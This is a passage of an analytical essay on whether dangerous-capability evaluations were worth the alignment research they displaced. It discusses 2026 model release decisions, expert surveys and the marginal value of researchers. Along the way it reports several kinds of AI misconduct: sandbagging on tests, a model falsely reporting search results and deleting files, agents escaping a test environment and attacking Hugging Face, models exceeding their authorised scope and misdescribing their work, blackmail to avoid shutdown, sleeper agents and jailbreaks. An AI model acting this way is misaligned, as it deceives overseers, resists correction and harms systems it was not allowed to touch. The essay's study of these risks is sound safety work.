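If alignment research means only theory, p is much smaller, perhaps 1% to 5%, because few evaluators have the mathematical background and the theory groups offered very few jobs.

The well-known careers have little effect on the estimate. If all the former alignment researchers in the middle case would have stayed in alignment, instead of 70%, p would rise by only three percentage points. Raising the figure for new entrants from 40% to 60% would add seven points. METR, Apollo and UK AISI could narrow the range considerably by asking recent recruits what other jobs they applied for and which offers they turned down.

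## The value of measuring dangerous capabilities

Even if a quarter of evaluators would otherwise have done alignment research, the growth of evaluation was a loss only if their evaluation work was worth less than the research they would have done. An evaluation doesn't make a model safer by itself, but supporters expect its results to change what people believe about the model, and those beliefs to change company or government decisions in ways that prevent harm or give alignment researchers more time. In 2026 companies held back several models because of their own tests and concerns, but there is much less evidence that outsiders' capability tests had the same effect.

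### The proponents' case

Barnes explained the reasoning in her 2023 talk on safety evaluations and standards. She asked how a company could end up building an AI that threatened humanity, since hardly anyone would do so on purpose. The company's staff might wrongly think the system was safe, or they might know it was risky but expect a competitor to build something just as dangerous if they held back. A reliable test would correct the mistaken belief. It could also relieve the competitive pressure if it was specific enough for rival companies to agree in advance on what each would do when a model crossed a given threshold.

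Barnes thought companies might accept such agreements more readily than their behaviour suggested. A company that thinks dangerous AI is far off gives up little by promising to stop if a test shows otherwise. She hoped that evaluators could write a good standard, persuade a few friendly companies to adopt it, and then propose that governments make it compulsory. She expected this to delay dangerous AI at most temporarily, and hoped to gain "something like a year" when models were already very capable, so that alignment researchers could study those models and use them in their work.

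Apollo Research published a similar theory of change. Evaluations would identify misaligned or dangerously capable systems, making developers less likely to deploy them or give them the access they needed to do damage. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour might also convince policymakers that alignment is a serious problem, and lead them to require safety measures or slow AI development. Apollo listed the plan's assumptions, including that regulations would require independent audits and action after a worrying result.

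Companies can also commit in advance to act on evaluation results. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, by METR's policy director, Painter (2025), describes safety policies in which a company names a capability and the security measures it will adopt once a model has it. If the company keeps its word, it adopts those measures when an evaluation finds the capability.

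The value of an evaluator's work is roughly the chance that it changes what a company believes about a model, times the chance that a changed belief changes a decision, times the value of a better decision. Suppose that for a year of work these are 30%, 20% and 50 units. The year's work is then worth 0.3 × 0.2 × 50, or 3 units. If companies acted on only 2% of changed beliefs, it would be worth 0.3 units, even with equally skilled evaluators and equally good tests.

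That difference could settle the dispute. In the earlier example, where a quarter of evaluators would have produced 2 units each in alignment and the rest nothing, evaluation breaks even when *e* is 0.5. Evaluation is well worth doing if *e* is 3 and a net loss if it is 0.3. Because *e* is a product, raising the chance of a changed decision from 2% to 4% would double it. Raising the chance of a changed belief from 30% to 60% would also double it but seems much harder, so extra effort may help more if it goes toward changing decisions.

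### What a failed test leaves open

When a model breaks into a computer during a test, the testers know that it can. When it fails, they know only that it didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and number of attempts they gave it. A test therefore puts a lower bound on a model's capability. (A success can mislead too, if the model cheated or had seen the answer in training, but testers can look for signs of that.)

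When a model succeeds only rarely, there can be a large gap between what evaluators see and what a criminal could do with it. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. Evaluators who run the task 20 times have an 82% chance of seeing no success. A criminal who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one.

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study of research priorities published by the think tank IAPS, warned that such a model could do badly on safety tests and use the hidden ability after its release. It added that developers can have a reason to understate a model's abilities if a high score would bring it under stricter rules. One surveyed expert thought researchers could probably detect abilities they already suspected, but would find it much harder to detect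 those nobody had thought of.

In her 2023 talk, Barnes said evaluators can counter sandbagging by training the model on the dangerous task itself. The training should bring out any ability the model is hiding, unless the model can resist being changed by training, which she thought would take something close to superintelligence. This only works when a company lets evaluators train the model, and OpenAI hadn't let her team train GPT-4.

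She also wanted to know how far a failing model was from succeeding. Her team would correct a mistake by hand and see whether the model then finished the task or ran into new problems. The models of early 2023 were far from succeeding. When her team asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, to improve its own code, it searched a file, found nothing, wrote that it had found matches and made up a summary of them. It also tended to delete the files on the server it was running on. Evaluators could safely conclude that this model was not about to copy itself across the internet, even if their prompts were far from ideal.

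Testers can't draw that conclusion about models like the ones that escaped OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Barnes expected this in 2023, when she said that the only reason to feel safe about current models was that they couldn't do much harm, and that evaluators might later have to rely on a model's refusal to do harm it was capable of. They would then need to know whether the refusal was genuine. As models pass more thresholds, fewer capability results will be reassuring, and companies will have to base more of their safety case on alignment and safeguards. A capability evaluator's work may therefore have been more valuable in 2023 than it is now, except in areas where models are still below the thresholds.

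Reassuring results also have a downside. A commenter on the ControlAI adviser's essay pointed out that when evaluators tell someone unfamiliar with AI that a model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe, that person may worry less about AI in general. The commenter thought people would later regret having been reassured. This would, uncomfortably, make some accurate results harmful, but the commenter admitted that such reasoning isn't a solid basis for deciding what to tell people. Evaluators would do better to explain how quickly the result could go out of date.

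### The case from ControlAI, and the replies

The ControlAI adviser's essay from early 2026 is the most sustained attack on the theory of change. The adviser argues that evaluations depend on regulations that don't exist and shift the burden of proof away from AI companies, and that evaluators aren't independent of those companies.

The first criticism rests on Apollo's own assumptions. If no law requires audits or specifies what a company must do after a bad result, the company can release the model anyway. The adviser wrote that, as far as they knew, external evaluation had never led anyone to block, delay or restrict a model before deployment.

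A commenter replied that regulations do exist, naming the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, a Texas law and South Korea's AI Framework Act. The commenter believed that evaluators' work had often helped to get these rules passed and taken seriously. Another commenter said that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice requires outside evaluations of systemic risks. These replies show that the adviser was wrong to claim there was no regulation. But Apollo's plan also depends on laws that require action after a worrying result, and neither commenter showed that existing laws require this.

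That gap seems to have remained in the United States in late November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to fill it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the law would require government agencies or licensed outside organisations to test frontier models. Regulators could block a model's release, or even a company's internal use of it, if the risk was unacceptable. The essay containing the proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), lists testing and auditing as one of five principles for legislation.

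Other commenters defended evaluation as preparation for such a law. Without tested methods, legislators could still create an agency with broad powers and let it work out the details, but that takes more political support, and procedure might slow the agency down. One commenter compared AI with medicines. In 1962, after a drug disaster caused a public outcry, American legislators greatly strengthened the Food and Drug Administration and made manufacturers prove that their drugs worked. The commenter argued that this was possible only because earlier, weaker rules had prepared the way.

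On this comparison, the value of evaluation depends on whether and when a strong law arrives. If one arrives in 2027, evaluators working from 2023 to 2026 will have developed methods that regulators can use from its first day. If none ever arrives, most of that preparation is wasted. Even if a law does arrive, fewer people could have produced most of the value, since a regulator needs a working method and some staff who understand it, and can hire more once it has a budget.

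The adviser's second charge is that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Leading AI experts have warned of human extinction and disagree about almost everything else, including how to make advanced AI safe. The adviser thinks companies should therefore have to prove beyond a shadow of doubt that their work won't kill everyone. Evaluators instead let development continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. The main reply was that in common-law countries an activity is legal until a legislature restricts it, so the public has to make the case for regulation whatever evaluators do.

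That reply is right about the law, but the adviser objects to a principle, and the lower-bound problem strengthens the objection. If a model's failure on a test can't prove that it is safe, then a system that permits everything not yet proven dangerous will sometimes permit dangerous models. UK AISI acknowledges that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to declare any system safe. Still, evaluation can shift the burden of proof to developers. Under the threshold rules that ARC Evals proposed, once a model crossed the threshold, its developer would have to show that it behaved as intended. The adviser's objection is strongest for models below the threshold, because their developers wouldn't have to show anything.

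The third charge is that evaluators aren't independent. Companies decide whether evaluators get access to a model, when they get it, and what they must keep secret. The adviser quotes Barnes, who told 80,000 Hours that she wouldn't describe METR's work up to then as "meaningful oversight". Some of it had been done under nondisclosure agreements, and METR had no formal permission to alert anyone if it found something concerning. The adviser also reports insiders saying they couldn't criticise AI companies in public without losing access.

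The adviser also lists personal ties. Senior evaluators have worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. Commenters found this argument much weaker than the one about access. Financial regulators also hire people from the firms they regulate, because few others understand the subject. Several commenters preferred to judge evaluators by what they had done. One commenter was more sympathetic and thought a competent team with no connection to the companies' social circle would be very valuable.

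The adviser also searched the evaluators' websites for the word "extinction" and found no results for UK AISI, two for METR and one for Apollo. In the adviser's experience, outsiders take this silence as confirmation that the situation isn't urgent. When ControlAI wants to persuade people, it tends to use the research group Palisade's report on models that resist being shut down, or Anthropic's experiments in which models resorted to blackmail. If such evidence of misbehaviour changes more minds than capability scores do, people who hope to influence policy should perhaps run different experiments, some of them closer to alignment research.

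### Release decisions in 2026

The adviser's claim that no external evaluation had held back a model is a useful test of the theory of change, and there were several cases in 2026 to test it on.

| Decision in 2026 | Who raised the concern | Concern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos preview, April | Anthropic | Cybersecurity | A few partners got access |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Reportedly an outside company, then the US government | A way around the safeguards | Anthropic switched both off after release |
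| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI's researchers | Exceeding its authority, and how it reported its work | OpenAI held back the release |
| New Anthropic models, November | Anthropic | Filters against misuse were not good enough | Anthropic paused general release |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Anthropic | No incident; Anthropic had raised its standards | Training moved back by at least six weeks |

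The June case comes closest to contradicting the adviser. According to Daily Excelsior's *Anthropic Ships Its Most Powerful Model With Built-In Refusals*, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the government ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell who was a foreign national, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak that a third-party company had reportedly found.

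So a finding from outside the company did lead a government to constrain a model. But the government acted after the release, and the finding was about how well the safeguards worked. Siddiqui reported in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models* (2026) that Anthropic called the flaw minor and said competing models such as GPT-5.5 had it too. Anthropic also said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that the order gave no technical details.

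If Anthropic was right, the government made an expensive decision on poor evidence. Supporters of evaluation could reasonably say that this happens when officials have power but no good measurements. A careful comparison of Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 would have shown whether switching off one of them achieved anything. The case therefore weakens the adviser's claim that outside findings never matter, but gives little support to the belief that they lead to better decisions.

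OpenAI itself chose to delay GPT-6.1 Astra, and the concerns came from its own researchers, as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it described its work to the user. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and getting it to persist when a task is difficult. These are tendencies rather than capabilities, so the case shows the value of testing alignment more than that of testing dangerous capabilities.

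Capability seems to have mattered more with Mythos. Anthropic restricted the preview to a handful of partners because of cybersecurity concerns, then expanded access to hundreds of organisations in early June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, recounts Amodei's later statement that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead over its competitors. If so, concern about a dangerous capability led Anthropic to sacrifice much of its lead, as the theory of change predicts, but this happened inside the company that built the model.

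Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes two decisions that other reports of Anthropic's November announcement sometimes conflated. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It paused releases because its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse, had fallen short of the standard it thought more capable models required. Amodei said no safety problem had prompted the training delay. Neither decision followed directly from a test of what a model could do, although stronger capabilities are why better classifiers are needed.

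No outside capability test stopped a release in any of the five cases. The narrow form of the adviser's claim therefore holds for these cases, but it tells us little about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The argument about diverted researchers applies to them too, since someone who tests models at Anthropic could have worked on alignment there. Their results reach the people who decide on a release, which outsiders' results may not. But their employers would probably have found someone else to run most of these tests, so any one safety-minded evaluator may make little difference.

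Outside testers had more trouble getting access to models, and without access to a model they can't change decisions about it. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but not Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Later in September, according to press reports, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with the institute until American authorities had tested them.

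Even full access has not guaranteed evaluators influence. In 2024 the American and British institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first joint evaluation of its kind. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level, and that jailbreaks got it to give answers it should have withheld. The American institute's testing agreements with companies were voluntary. Anthropic could still use the results in its decisions, but neither institute had a threshold that would have obliged the company to act.

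Anthropic has since given much closer access to METR, SecureBio and Accenture, whose evaluators now work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei had admitted in September that Anthropic's own safety reports, though hundreds of pages long, have a basic limit because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treats that sentence as the most important in Amodei's essay. Embedded evaluators could notice what Anthropic leaves out of a report. But they are there at the company's invitation, so the adviser's worry about independence applies to them too, unless a law gives them a right to stay.

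### What a delay is worth

A company that holds back a model prevents harm only if it uses the time well and competitors don't take its place. Anthropic's training delay gives some idea of how a company can use a pause. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

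If 100 people did this work for only the six weeks, they would contribute nearly 12 person-years. If there are 100 evaluators and a quarter of them would otherwise have worked on alignment, the field loses 25 person-years annually, about twice as much. Much of the effort during the delay will go into security rather than alignment, and no evaluation caused the delay. But the figures show why supporters of evaluation care so much about pauses. If half of the work went into alignment, an evaluator who brought about one such delay would add about six person-years of alignment research.

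Delays are probably worth more later in AI development than earlier. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 were premature, because the models of the time could not act as coherent agents or deceive people. He compares studying alignment in them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The year or so that Barnes hoped to gain would also have come when models were already very capable. If they are right, evaluators who spent 2023 and 2024 building tests for later models may have been more useful than they appear from the release decisions of those years.

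Competition limits how long one company can wait. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. A company that stopped alone for a year would probably lose its lead, and someone else would release a similar model. Barnes proposed a standard that rivals adopt together. Amodei hopes an example will be enough to start with, and Johnson describes the pause as partly an attempt to get other companies to call for a larger one.

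The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* gives a reason to doubt voluntary delays. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training begins, so only the company can say that a delay took place. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The post accepts that Anthropic moved something in its schedule, because the company had already disclosed the delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates, which would be valuable even though it does not involve measuring a model's capabilities.

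### Ngo's criteria

Ngo accepts that evaluations can be valuable but thinks people propose many bad ones. He judges evaluations on four criteria and says he often sees proposals that fail all four.

He wants evaluations to measure something researchers can study rigorously. A laboratory test can show whether a model finds flaws in software, but not how much the model will affect the economy, because that depends on how people use it and on what society is like at the time. He also wants evaluations to be simple, because every arbitrary choice gives the designers another way to get the result they wanted, and onlookers are aware of this.

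His second criterion is that an evaluation should be informative over a wide range of capability. People learn something new from a pass-or-fail result only during the short period when models go from failing to passing. A graded measure would let them extrapolate and see the change coming. Barnes similarly told Filan that she wanted a scale of danger with even steps.

The other two criteria are that an evaluation should test something people outside the AI safety community already find worrying, such as hacking or deception, and that its designers should know what action they want a bad result to cause. When nobody knows what the response should be, Ngo thinks working that out is often more valuable than building another test. Some evaluators who followed this advice would move into policy, since working out how a government should respond to a dangerous model requires little machine learning.

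Ngo also expects model releases, demonstrations and near-disasters to spur people to act much more than evaluations do. The events of 2026 mostly support this view. Ball notes that Amodei said he changed his mind about slowing down because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. The Hugging Face attack did happen during a cybersecurity evaluation, but the models' escape was what alarmed people, and few would have paid as much attention to their scores.

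When a commenter asked Ngo whether he would have argued against particular grants, he said that he still favoured people working on evaluations and funding talented people to do it. He wanted to change how they did the research, so he isn't among those who think too many people work on evaluations. His view implies that the value of an evaluator's work varies enormously depending on the project, and that a funder could achieve more by improving the worst projects than by moving their staff to alignment.

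### How experts ranked the options

Two surveys asked people who know the field where more effort should go. O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate those they knew. Only 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. They used a scale from 1 to 5 to show how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the average answers importance and tractability, and multiplied them to score how promising each area was.

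O'Brien and colleagues count six of the ten most promising areas as involving better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Tests of whether AI can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons ranked second, and tests of cyber capability ranked fifth. Their category is broader than dangerous capability evaluations, strictly defined, because one of the top ten areas combines tests for deception and scheming with tests for persuasion. Still, the result is the best evidence that specialists value this work, and O'Brien and colleagues concluded that it was underfunded relative to its importance.

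The way they scored tractability had a large effect on the ranking, as a few of the areas show.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| Quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities | 4.25 | 4.25 | 18.1 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.5 |
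| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.9 |

Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that ARC's theorists work on, got the same score for importance as quantifying cyber threats, but it ended up far lower because the experts doubted that $10 million would bring measurable progress within two years. An evaluation team can build a new set of tests and show the results in that time, while a theorist might need ten years and have nothing to show until the end. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put long-term research at a disadvantage, and they list eliciting latent knowledge among the strategic opportunities for funders who can wait. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years has less reason to correct for that disadvantage, because research that takes ten years may come too late.

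The question about importance may also favour evaluation, because an attack that killed 200 people and the extinction of humanity would both count as severe harm. A critic who cares mainly about extinction might accept that weapons tests would prevent many smaller disasters and still think alignment matters far more.

Another problem is that only three people rated the evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If one of them had rated importance 3 instead of 5, the area would have dropped from second place to fourteenth. Experts also rated the areas they knew best, so a specialist in these evaluations never had to compare them with alignment theory, and each group may have favored its own subject.

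The experts assessed the value of an additional $10 million in early 2025, before METR and Resolution each secured far larger sums. If the most useful projects were the first to get money, another $10 million would now achieve less in both evaluation and alignment theory than the survey suggests.

In February 2026, the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. Attendees rated how the resources devoted to various risks should change, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by people using AI had the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, mainly because attendees who expected human-level AI after 2032 wanted less work on it.

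The organisers also asked attendees to choose up to three fields, from a list of 14, that most needed significantly more resources. Attendees most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and advocacy aimed at companies. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%. That option doesn't separate evaluation from alignment, so the answers don't show which of the two the leaders would rather expand. In memos written for the meeting, there was broad agreement that existing evaluation practices were necessary but insufficient, and that voluntary commitments needed independent oversight.

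Commenters on the results doubted the survey's sample and its wording. One thought the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety, and that some had answered shortly after reading widely shared memos on takeover by humans. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. The same commenter pointed out that "more" could mean a larger share of a fixed budget or just growth, and that anyone who took it the first way would have to give something a lower rating.

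Taken at face value, the answers suggest that these leaders would put the next person into advocacy or policy before evaluation or alignment research. That preference is closer to the ControlAI adviser's position than to the complaint that evaluation took too many people from alignment.

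## The value of an additional alignment researcher

The fourth premise compares *e*, the value of a year of an evaluator's work, with *a*, the value of a year the same person might have spent on alignment research. An extra alignment researcher is valuable only if they make alignment failure less likely, and how much one person can do that differs a great deal between theory, interpretability and training methods. Critics often support a high *a* by pointing out how much humanity would lose if alignment failed, but this doesn't show how much one more researcher would reduce the risk.

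### Diminishing returns

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano estimated that humanity can expect to lose something like 10% of the future by getting alignment wrong. He distinguished the size of this loss from how strongly it responds to effort (its elasticity). He thought that a group of people working on the problem in advance could easily reduce the 10% by a big chunk.

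Let R be the risk from misaligned AI, n the number of researchers in an area, and ε the percentage by which R falls when n grows by 1%. One more person enlarges the area by a fraction 1/n, so the risk falls by about ε·R/n. Suppose R is 10%, and 300 people work on incremental improvements with an ε of 0.1. One more researcher in that area reduces the risk by 0.0033 percentage points. Now suppose 12 people work on theory, with an ε of only 0.01. One more theorist reduces the risk by 0.0083 points, two and a half times as much. An additional researcher can therefore reduce risk more in a small area, even if growing that area by 1% reduces risk less.

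Dividing by n builds in diminishing returns, which are normal in research because the first people take the most promising problems and the best supervisors. But if everything depends on one discovery, returns may hardly diminish at first. Suppose each theorist independently has a 1% chance of making the discovery in time. Twelve theorists would together have an 11% chance, and a thirteenth would add 0.89 percentage points, almost as much as the first. With 300 theorists, the chance would be 95%, and one more would add only 0.05 points.

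The value of an additional alignment researcher depends heavily on whether researchers' chances of success are independent. If 12 researchers all pursue the same mistaken idea, a thirteenth who joins them adds nothing, and if the problem has no solution, nobody adds anything.

### An extra theorist

Even supporters of theoretical alignment research consider it a long shot. Christiano, for example, estimated a 10% chance that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals. There were also few jobs in theory until ARC and Resolution began to expand in 2026.

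Some people doubt that theory can come before practice at all. In the thread under *PSA*, one commenter claimed that almost every science since the 18th century grew by trial and error, with the abstract theory coming later. Another listed examples, such as steam engines, which came about a century before thermodynamics, and canning, which came about 50 years before germ theory explained why it worked. Others offered general relativity as a counterexample, since Einstein derived it largely from principles and physicists have spent a century confirming it. Commenters also argued over the atomic bomb, whose designers understood chain reactions in advance but had to measure many of the quantities they needed.

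The most useful comment in that exchange was that understanding a problem can reduce the number of attempts needed to solve it. Someone who knows germ theory would think of boiling the can on the first attempt, while someone who doesn't may discover this only after spoiling a lot of food. On this view, an extra theorist is worth much more if people get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligent system than if they get many.

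### An extra interpretability researcher

Interpretability had about 122 full-time staff in 2025 by McAleese's count, so one more person is a small addition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey by 27 researchers, concluded that many studies assume that understanding how models work makes them safer, and that this assumption is "largely untested".

Some evidence supports the argument. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that ordinary behavioural tests can miss, and others have detected that behaviour from the models' internal activity. If models get better at recognising tests, a method that doesn't depend on observing the harmful behaviour becomes more valuable.

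But Barez and colleagues also report cases in which interpretability added little. AI agents that investigate other models did not clearly do better with interpretability tools than with behavioural tests alone. Explanations that look rigorous can also turn out to be incomplete. One team explained how small networks learn a family of mathematical operations, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found that both had missed part of the answer. That work used toy networks, whereas training one of the main analysis tools for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and the most advanced models are far larger.

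Interpretability shares a weakness with capability evaluation. A researcher who examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception can't rule out one in the other 70%, just as an evaluator can't rule out a capability because the model failed a test for it. The problem is worse with tools that require researchers to study a simpler stand-in for the model, because the stand-in may compute the same outputs differently.

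In their survey, Barez and colleagues treat opportunity cost as a risk of interpretability itself, warning that putting too much into it could leave systems less safe than spending the same resources on safety training or behavioural safeguards. They want funders to estimate the marginal gain in safety before making large investments, but they don't provide an estimate. They consider the lack of good evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing problem, so an extra person might add most by checking whether existing tools detect deception better than methods that need fewer resources, which a former evaluator might be rather good at.

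### An extra person on training methods

One person can visibly change how a company trains its models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with "agentic misalignment", which includes models using blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some example data, extra training tasks and artificial data for the system that rewards the model. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the measured rate of such behaviour was essentially zero. Leike credits one colleague with most of the work in a footnote.

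That colleague's *a* is still smaller than the result suggests, because Anthropic wanted the problem fixed, had the computing power to fix it, and would surely have assigned someone else to it.

Leike also mentions an informal poll of alignment managers from around November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. They were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. For a team of 20, that is two to five people. If all 20 were equally productive, the managers must have thought the tools raised each person's output by at least 11–33%. The poll suggests that in 2025 a company could already replace the least valuable part of a team's work with software, and the later experiments with automated researchers support this. It doesn't show that an extra researcher is worth little, because the same tools make that researcher more productive too.

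Companies may still do too little of this work. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, thinks they would need to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standards expected of nuclear reactors, and won't do so without regulation, according to the Transformer news article *No, alignment isn't solved*. If he is right, someone working on failures that customers don't notice could be worth much more than the next hire on a product team. That person would probably have to work outside the companies, where the largest models are harder to access.

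### Whether current methods carry over

People on both sides of this disagreement think today's models are fairly well aligned. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the public version of an internal Anthropic document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". The two sides disagree about what happens when models can do things that people can't check.

Leike makes the best case that current methods will carry over. Early in 2025 he wrote a worried internal memo because the first models trained heavily with reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) cheated on coding tests, lied and deceived. By January 2026 he thought the memo had aged badly. Anthropic's models had become much better behaved within six months, mostly through simple changes to training, and he saw similar progress at OpenAI and Google.

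He argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They don't need to align a superintelligence directly, and he doesn't claim that these methods would do that. They could check the model's work because alignment research is their own subject. If humans could eventually have found out how to align a superintelligence, such a model could do so faster.

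Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he had quit his safety job because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He expects people to get many attempts at alignment. New models need enormous capital, improve slowly during training and have so far improved smoothly from one to the next, so he doubts that any single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, who runs a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment.

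These three optimists disagree about how much the next researcher would add. Leike thinks that a solvable problem still needs people to solve it, which supports a high *a* for incremental work. If Garriga-Alonso is right that existing strategies will be enough, the people already carrying them out may be enough too. In that case, *a* could be low for everyone, because another researcher can add almost nothing even when the strategies are extremely valuable in total.

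The case on the other side begins with Leike's concession that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", since they can read and understand what their models produce. His team spent a good part of 2025 on supervising models at "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear measure of success, and made little progress. In 2023, Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* raised the underlying objection to training on human feedback, which is that people can't reliably rate work they don't understand.

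A commenter in the *PSA* thread drew the harshest conclusion from this. The commenter accepted that theory without experiments is very hard and has a poor record, but argued that an experiment on aligning a superintelligence requires a superintelligence, and if the method fails, there may be nobody left to try again. Someone else pointed out that chemistry survived an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory that killed five people. On this view, the difficulty of theory is no reason to prefer experiments, and the real alternative is an agreement not to build such systems. The first commenter called the choice between these a judgement call and didn't claim to have a decisive argument.

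*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that what AI companies call alignment is superficial and that real alignment requires understanding how a system works. That understanding would also help people build more capable systems, probably before it helped to align them. If so, even the deeper research that pessimists favour has a side effect that lowers *a*.

A reader of Leike's essay raised a different problem with automating alignment research. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A field staffed by copies of one model, or a few closely related models, would tend to make the same mistakes throughout. Research also involves too many small judgements, such as what to plot or which odd result to follow up, for people to check each one. If this is right, a human researcher with independent views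 could become more valuable as automation spreads, even if machines do most of the research.

The attack on Hugging Face and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra came after Leike's essay and fit both views. The two events suggest that current methods were not keeping up at OpenAI. But people noticed both problems and could learn from them, as Garriga-Alonso's argument requires.

The long reply to *PSA* takes a position between the two. Its author sees a real chance that current methods will never work particularly well, or will break down when AI begins to improve very quickly, but thinks it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help.

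Someone this uncertain can average over the possibilities, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a year of incremental work is worth 3 units if current methods carry over and 0.2 if they don't, while a year of work by an able theorist is worth 0.5 if they carry over and 10 if they don't. Suppose also that 100 evaluators produce 1 unit each. Otherwise, 22 of them would have done incremental work, 3 would have done theory, and 75 would have had jobs worth 0 units.

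| Chance that current methods carry over | Value of a year of incremental work | Value of a year of theory | Alignment work lost per 100 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.5 | 64 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 5.3 | 51 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 9.1 | 38 |

With these numbers, evaluation is never a net loss, because it produces 100 units in every row. More surprisingly, the total loss is smaller if one is pessimistic about current methods, because most of the people who moved would otherwise have done work that a pessimist considers nearly worthless. In the last row, moving the three theorists out of evaluation would gain 24 units, while moving the other 22 people into incremental work would lose 11. For the whole field to be a net loss in that row, one year of an able theorist's work would have to be worth about 30 years of an evaluator's. A pessimist therefore has a strong reason to recruit a few particular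 people, but little reason to want the evaluation field to shrink.

The table holds *e* constant, which favors the critics if alignment is hard, because a delay is worth more when researchers need the extra time. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that oversight by weaker AI systems has worked better than he expected but that a lot breaks down once models are far more capable than humans. He thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and he has written that it could fall to 7% with large investments in safety and the political will for international coordination. Evaluators who helped create that political will would be contributing to the same reduction in risk as alignment researchers.

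### Measurement as a part of alignment research

Evaluators may also help alignment researchers directly, which would raise *e* even if companies and governments made the same decisions. The long reply to *PSA* says it is very plausible that better scientific understanding and better measurement tools are "most of the action" in alignment. Its author might suggest building model organisms as the best way to work on alignment. These are models that researchers deliberately cause to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour.

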